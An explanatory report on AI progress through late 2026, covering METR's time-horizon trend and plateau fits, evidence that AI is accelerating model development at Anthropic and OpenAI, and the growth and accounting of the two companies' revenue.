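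The longer tasks introduced in November add another uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that, beyond the existing range of tasks, difficulty might not keep rising in the same way with the time humans need. For example, if many 40-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 20-hour ones, a modest improvement in models would make the horizon jump. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

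### Is the growth about to level off?

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the past trend can't rule out a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, and fitted this curve:

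h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ1 × d + δ2)))

In this formula, h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The other two letters set the steepness and timing of the rise. The horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month, at the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues' best fit put that point on 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

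This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. On the old tasks, a 20% error is about 28 minutes for GPT-5 and about one minute for GPT-4. After squaring, GPT-5's error counts roughly 650 times as much. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve, and the earlier years of exponential growth had almost no influence. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two fits by their errors isn't fair.

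Later models far exceeded the curve's ceiling, which is twice the horizon on 6 June 2025. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so the ceiling should be between about three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and the best models of November reached 27 hours. These later horizons were measured on new tasks, but the change of tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55%, so it is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

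Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ1 × base ability × (1 + γ2 × reasoning ability)

Each kind of ability follows its own S-curve, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

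This version was also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes and doubling every seven months gives about six hours by July 2026. Reasoning ability would then have been about halfway up its curve and base ability close to its limit, so the horizon could have risen to roughly 12 hours at most. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level in February.

The failure of these two forecasts doesn't rule out a later plateau, and Ge and colleagues said their aim was to show how fragile such forecasts are. They also proved that if a technology's separate improvements multiply together and each follows an S-curve, the total grows exponentially at first, slows as one improvement after another levels off, and flattens after the last. Continued exponential growth then depends on new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models, and no curve fitted to past horizons can predict those breakthroughs.

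METR had rejected S-curves for a related reason. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences between data points can produce very different ceilings. That also makes any early sign of a plateau hard to trust. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves and found that growth in the time horizon had sped up.

### Messier work and tasks that need judgment

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have answers that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or conditions that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

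How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer seven to 24 minutes. METR advises readers to compare a model's horizon with the work of a new hire or freelancer, not that of an experienced employee.

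Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a person needed to answer questions about videos was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

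Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the tasks models can handle in everyday work are much shorter than METR's estimates imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research tasks to calculate horizons at an 80% success rate. These were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's model and nine for Google's. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long for OpenAI's model and 41 times for Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

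Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using direct measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible to complete as described, an objection Naam discusses. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task at least once to rule this out. If a quarter of a company's tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% success overall, however short the tasks were. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to explain by these problems alone.

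In November METR also tested tasks that call for judgment and whose answers no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

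Models may fall short on open-ended work partly because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is much harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where the right choice may take months to become clear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's new tests, wasn't surprised by the models' shortcomings on such work.

Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the best models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard a design would have to meet for METR to use it. Ratings like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

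## Is AI shortening the time it takes to build the next AI?

AI is probably speeding up the development of new models, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance caused most of the current increase. Anthropic's researchers feel that AI speeds them up by far more. Much of the gap comes from parts of AI research that faster coding doesn't shorten.

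### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run an experiment and interpret the result. They repeat this many times, combine the changes that worked and train a new model. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out long tasks, can now write much of the code and start and monitor the experiments. If this help shortens the time it takes to build the next model, and that model helps more, the one after it should take even less time. In the extreme form of this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement.

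By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). This was one of three measurements Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others cover how well people oversee AI agents and how a lab divides its computing power.

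### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI can make a single task faster, a researcher's whole output larger, or the models themselves improve sooner. The speedup usually shrinks at each of these steps. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why a researcher gains less than the tasks do:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. If AI makes 80% of the work on a ten-day project ten times faster, those eight days shrink to 0.8. The other two days remain, so the project takes 2.8 days and the researcher works about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two days.

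| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 times overall | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 2.7 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but people do more of a task when it takes less effort. One Anthropic researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so staff left some experiments undone, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. The extra experiments have some value, though probably less on average than the ones they would have run anyway.

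This makes the amount of code a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold figure implies a more than twofold increase in a researcher's total output under every economic model Kwa tried, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

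The proviso matters a great deal. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code would have to include a lot that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. One reader of Kwa's note described something similar at work, where people could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

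Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition. It defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as AI help that is as useful to a company as having staff who, without AI, do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article, from April 2026, says Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be providing that much.

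Even a large speedup in researchers' work speeds up capabilities by less, partly because progress also depends on training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the rates used earlier, compute accounts for about 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and better methods account for 56%. To double total growth while training compute grows at the same rate, methods must contribute 156% of the current total instead of 56%, so they must improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra puts this figure at 2.5 to 3.

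Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, using a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of improvement in methods = √labour × √experiment compute

If experiment compute continues its previous trend, making methods improve 2.8 times as fast takes roughly eight times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour increase needed today may be about tenfold.

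By the same calculation, a researcher who works 3.6 times as fast, as in the example above, would improve methods about 1.9 times as fast. Capabilities would then advance about 1.5 times as fast, even though AI made most individual tasks ten times faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this effect. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's evaluators worked inside the company, together putting in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

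The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them. They also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Using these dates, they could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, and commercial decisions about launch dates mattered less.

The main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with the rate before then:

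| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgment of most of the team, using all evidence | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing other choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team also drew on unpublished evidence for its overall judgment, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

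The figure of 1.4 for all developers is considerably lower, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing their scores would understate its progress. If the first explanation is right, the figure for all developers would be the better guide to the industry.

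*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The unreleased models make it harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, though Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

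METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but said this was substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it used to be, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as it used to be, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.5 in the worked example.

The guess applies to October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

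In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people struggle to judge this kind of effect accurately. Enthusiastic users of the best model may also be more likely to vote in a chat poll.

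### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, since a lab's most valuable secrets are the methods that make its research faster. But without this evidence, outsiders can't check why METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which is the figure that matters most for deciding whether the loop has begun.

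METR disclosed two other possible influences on its work. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies if it criticized the redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

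In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

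The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI would meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's August report had rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

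After METR published its findings, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that many of them matched his view, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Others were more surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated from its researchers' daily use of AI that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without needing help, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, this is equivalent to the length of tasks agents can complete doubling about every four months. Naam's analysis found much slower growth from June onward, so most of the improvement may have come in the spring.

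Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring may matter because an agent that notices a failing run at night can save many hours of expensive computing.

The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. People mostly delegate work they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length is probably lower. The trend is harder to interpret, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved.

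OpenAI's earlier figures had similar gaps. In August, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had more computing power, so OpenAI could not tell how much of the increase came from agents.

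OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents rose quickly in the autumn. In mid-August the median researcher who used them spent more than $600 a day, and the top tenth spent over $7,000, according to Gear Live (2026). By the November report the median was $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. Because spending is an input, the fourfold rise in the median is clearer evidence of how much the company values the agents' help than of how much research they produce.

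*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. Adding three agent days to each human day would amount to a fourfold increase in output only if agents worked on the same kinds of problem as humans and did them equally well, and the success rates suggest otherwise. OpenAI also announced that month that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Gear Live pointed out that the company had set and defined the goal, then measured and graded its own result.

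### Research that agents still fail at

Agents have done much worse on complete research projects than on short tasks. Fair tests of such projects are hard to design, because a model may already have read about the discovery it is supposed to make. For example, an evaluator could ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that people recently developed, but the test would stop working soon after that method became public.

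Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), avoided this problem by giving agents two research questions that researchers had already answered in work not yet published. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, although the agents had managed all the engineering. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. The team, part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, had recorded its predictions before the runs, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

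This study is small, with only two research questions, and it tested agents working alone, whereas labs mostly use them to help people. An agent that never has a good idea can still double a research group's output if the group has many ideas it lacks the time to test. The failures therefore don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. They suggest that people still do most of the choosing what to try and judging the results, and that these tasks limit the overall speedup in Amdahl's formula.

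### What could make the loop speed up or fade

AI progress accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its methods, and each doubling produces AI that makes research 40% faster. If each doubling takes 20% more work than the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.4, or 10.3 months, and the two after that take 8.8 and 7.6 months. If each doubling instead takes 60% more work than the last, the intervals grow to 13.7, 15.7 and 17.9 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting more useful.

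In the first case, the intervals would never add up to more than 84 months, however many doublings there were. A lab can't make infinitely many improvements in seven years, so something else would eventually limit the pace, such as the three or four months a large training run takes. The calculation is useful mainly for the near term, before such limits take effect.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the returns to AI research under these conditions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked for bottlenecks or how close any might be.

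Experiment compute is the most likely bottleneck. Cotra gave labour and compute equal weight, but the result depends heavily on this choice. For methods to improve 2.8 times as fast while compute stayed on its previous trend, labour would have to grow about fourfold if it had 70% of the weight, and about thirtyfold if it had 30%. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test and all the chips were already busy, extra labour would add nothing.

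Agents can ease this shortage by designing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts or testing ideas on smaller models. But Patel and Han found that small tests can miss advances that help mainly in very large training runs. Agents also need chips to run, so a lab that uses more agents may have less computing power left for the experiments they propose.

The speedup also depends on whether research makes AI more capable or only more efficient. A method that runs an existing model at a tenth of the cost lets a lab run ten times as many copies or spend the savings on experiments, but the copies have the same weaknesses. In Amdahl's formula, efficiency mostly raises s, the speed of the work AI can already do, while new capabilities raise f, the share of the work it can do at all. If that share is 80%, the overall gain can't exceed fivefold, however fast the AI works. Raising the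 share to 95% gives almost sevenfold with no increase in speed. A feedback loop based on efficiency alone would therefore tend to fade, unless the cheaper computing also helped researchers build more capable models.

### Other causes of faster progress

AI capabilities can start improving faster even if AI tools aren't helping researchers. Reasoning models were probably the main cause of OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when even the best models could manage only short research tasks. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 could have begun the same way, with Anthropic benefiting later from a method that had already worked elsewhere. This is consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025.

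That kind of gain should fade once a lab already uses a large share of its compute for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, and its newest internal models made a lasting change look more likely. This is evidence for AI assistance, but not very strong, because reasoning models also steepened OpenAI's trend for more than a year.

Spending and hiring are harder to separate from AI's contribution because they rose at the same time. METR's finding on training compute rules out the simplest spending explanation, that Anthropic began to scale up its training runs faster. But money also pays for experiments, training data and people. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

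Competition mostly affects when companies release their models, so it can explain shorter gaps between launches. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not launched. Strong competition for customers could still speed up research by leading companies to spend more and move staff from other work, and no public data separate that effect from the effect of AI assistance.

OpenAI's results give some reason for caution. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's models should have pulled ahead of their trend too. GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on the existing trend in September 2026, although safety tests had delayed its release, and an earlier release would have put it somewhat ahead of the trend. Anthropic may have better agents or use them better. It may also have started from a slower pace, in which case some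 of its acceleration was catching up.

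## How fast has AI revenue grown?

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tripled in 2024, grew almost fivefold in 2025 and grew faster still in the first eight months of 2026. Growth then slowed, and by the end of November OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Most of the published figures are projections from a few weeks of sales, and the two companies count some sales differently.

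### Annualized and recognized revenue

AI companies usually announce their annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is what a company records for a period under accounting rules. The faster a company grows, the larger the gap between the two figures. The table shows three imaginary companies that each take in $100 million in January and then grow at different rates.

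| Monthly growth | Revenue in December | Run rate in December | Recognized revenue for the year | Run rate / recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $112 million | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.06 |
| 10% | $285 million | $3.4 billion | $2.1 billion | 1.6 |
| 20% | $743 million | $8.9 billion | $4.0 billion | 2.25 |

The run rate accurately forecasts the next year's revenue only if sales stay at their December level. If the fastest-growing of these companies kept growing by 20% a month, it would book about $35 billion the next year, four times its run rate. It would book less than its run rate if its customers left.

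Anthropic's 2025 figures look much like the bottom row. Its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of the year, but its recognized revenue for the year was just under $4.6 billion, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* ("Anthropic's $2 trillion share sale exposes its own weak spot"), a summary of Reuters reporting on the company's confidential prospectus. Press reports sometimes mix the two measures. Quartz (2026) compared Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May 2026 with the roughly $10 billion it "brought in during all of 2025", which is more than twice its recognized revenue for that year.

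The companies' formulas are similar. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026). In March 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI multiplied four weeks of total revenue by 13. OpenAI has since declined to explain its method to *Fortune*, so the method may have changed.

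Unusual sales can distort a run rate based on four weeks of revenue. Willison (2026) cites an anonymous claim, reported by Axios, that one company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no employee usage limits. If that is true, and the month fell within the four-week window, that customer's spending added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, or 13% of the $47 billion it announced that May. Epoch AI, which collects such reports in a database, warns that no single figure should be considered completely reliable.

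Anthropic's later accounts support its run rates. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, very close to the run rate it had announced midway through that quarter.

### Sales through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

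Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's accounting method inflated revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it is the principal in these sales, meaning the party that sets the price and delivers the service, and that accounting rules therefore require it to record the full amount as revenue.

According to the prospectus, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic paid them about 16 cents of each of those dollars, or $351 million in all. Subtracting those fees would lower its revenue for the year by about 8%.

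The method has even less effect on Anthropic's growth rate. Cloud platforms' share of revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. If the platforms took 16% throughout, subtracting their fees would lower revenue by about 2% in 2023 and 8% in 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold over those two years, and subtracting the fees would make that growth about 6% smaller.

The choice of method makes a much bigger difference for OpenAI. In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that its run rate was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* put it at almost $50 billion. Mills reports that the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The adjustment is probably so large because OpenAI now books little or nothing when Microsoft sells its models. *OpenAI revenue gap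 came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from those sales around April, although the $40 billion run rate reported in August still included some.

Dina also describes a different explanation, from The Information. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told investors that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and one investor then estimated the total. Adding 70% to the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion, so the investor may have started from the wrong base. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September would imply about $29 billion at the end of June.

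OpenAI's recognized revenue fits the lower figure. The company booked $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* ("OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue reportedly falls short of internal targets") (杨, 2026). A run rate that rose steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion over three months would produce about $9.7 billion.

### From $1 billion to $50 billion

The table shows when each company's run rate passed four milestones, with the time since the previous milestone in brackets. Companies rarely announce the exact day, so most dates are estimates that assume steady growth between two reported figures.

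| Run rate | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About August 2023 | January 2025 |
| $10 billion | About June 2025 (22 months) | January 2026 (12 months) |
| $30 billion | About July 2026 (13 months) | About the start of April 2026 (under 3 months) |
| $50 billion | Almost reached by the end of September 2026 (about 3 months) | About the start of June 2026 (2 months) |

The first date for OpenAI is the date of a news report listed in *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). The second is based on Epoch AI's run rates of $5 billion at the beginning of 2025 and $13 billion that August. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* puts the company's annualized revenue above $25 billion at the end of February 2026. The third date is based on that figure and the June estimate above.

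Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $1 billion in January 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. It was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April that the run rate had passed $30 billion. It then rose to $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July.

The time between milestones shrinks partly because the later steps are proportionally smaller. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion takes 3.3 doublings, but $30 billion to $50 billion takes only 0.7. Doubling times correct for this. Anthropic's run rate doubled about every 3.6 months between $1 billion and $10 billion, every 1.7 months up to $30 billion and every 2.7 months up to $50 billion. Its growth was already slowing by June, even though the last step took the least time. OpenAI's doubling time rose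 from 6.6 months to 8.2 on the way to $30 billion, then fell to about four during the summer of 2026. The lost Microsoft revenue accounts for part of OpenAI's earlier slowdown.

You and Bye add the two companies together, because some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with and overtaking its rival:

| Period | Combined run rate | Implied yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
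| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 7.4 months |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times | 4.1 months |

Revenue accelerated on these figures. Adding the companies' revenue together cancels out the effect of customers switching between them, but the combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's does. Suppose one company starts at $2 billion and triples every year, while another starts at $0.1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from $2.1 billion to $7 billion, $28 billion and then $154 billion. It grows 3.3-fold in the first year, fourfold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

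The actual acceleration was greater than in this example, and in 2026 the extra growth came from Anthropic. Its run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in seven months, or about 30-fold a year, up from about ninefold in 2025. OpenAI's run rate rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in mid-August 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. That is slightly slower than the 3.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) reported for the period from the end of 2023 to August 2025.

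Growth across the wider industry is harder to measure because AI companies are often each other's customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* describes a count of 34 AI start-ups, including both companies, with a combined run rate of nearly $80 billion in mid-2026, up 112% in six months. At that pace, the total would grow 4.5-fold in a year. But when a programmer pays for Cursor, a coding tool in the count, and Cursor pays Anthropic for the model behind it, the total includes some of the same money twice. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that removes such duplicates and puts the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year in August.

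### Comparisons with earlier companies

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. They cite Exponential View's finding that growth at traditional software companies usually peaks and then levels off within a year or two of the company finding a market. According to an Epoch AI analysis, OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.4-fold a year after passing $1 billion, and Anthropic's grew about tenfold. Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026.

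In April 2026 the chief executive of the news site Axios, Jim VandeHei, looked for any company in any era that had expanded its sales as quickly at that size without acquisitions, and found none. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* gives these as the nearest matches:

- Google went from about $400 million to $6 billion between 2002 and 2005.
- Zoom, the video-call company, roughly quadrupled its revenue during the Covid-19 pandemic.
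- Snowflake, which sells data software to businesses, took a decade to reach $1 billion.

Google's revenue growth averaged about 2.5-fold a year over three years. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $30 billion in about 15 months, or about 15-fold a year, from a larger starting base than Google's.

Axios also calculated that Anthropic grew by nearly four times as many dollars in one quarter as Google had in those three years. The figures support this, with Anthropic adding $21 billion and Google $5.6 billion, but Anthropic's is a run rate and Google's is full-year revenue. Comparing dollar gains also favours the company that was already bigger. Google's revenue grew 15-fold over the three years, while Anthropic's run rate grew 3.3-fold in the quarter.

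Percentages are biased the other way, towards small companies. A start-up with $1 million in revenue can grow tenfold by signing one $9 million contract, but a company with $10 billion would need another $90 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, so it grew more than 35-fold to reach a $1 billion run rate the following year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years, but the run rate was below $1 billion for most of that time. A fair comparison measures every company's growth from the same starting revenue, as Epoch AI's growth rates do for OpenAI and Anthropic.

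Revenue comparisons also leave out the cost of growth. A company can increase its sales quickly by charging less than it spends, and AI companies need far more computing power for each sale than ordinary software companies. 杨 reports that OpenAI's adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter of 2026 to −109% in the third, when it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs, with operating expenses of $17.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion.

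### The slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic's preparations for selling shares to the public gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading AI company's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the figures from the prospectus as amended on 2 November:

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Growth if that rate lasted a year |
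|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 35 times |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.7 times |

The last column shows each quarterly rate compounded over four quarters, so the third-quarter figure is 1.47^4, or about 4.7. At that rate revenue doubles every 5.4 months, the same pace as the two companies' combined run rate in 2025. The slowdown was still severe, because the dollar gain also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

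Year-over-year comparisons don't show this change. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, but most of that increase had happened by the end of June.

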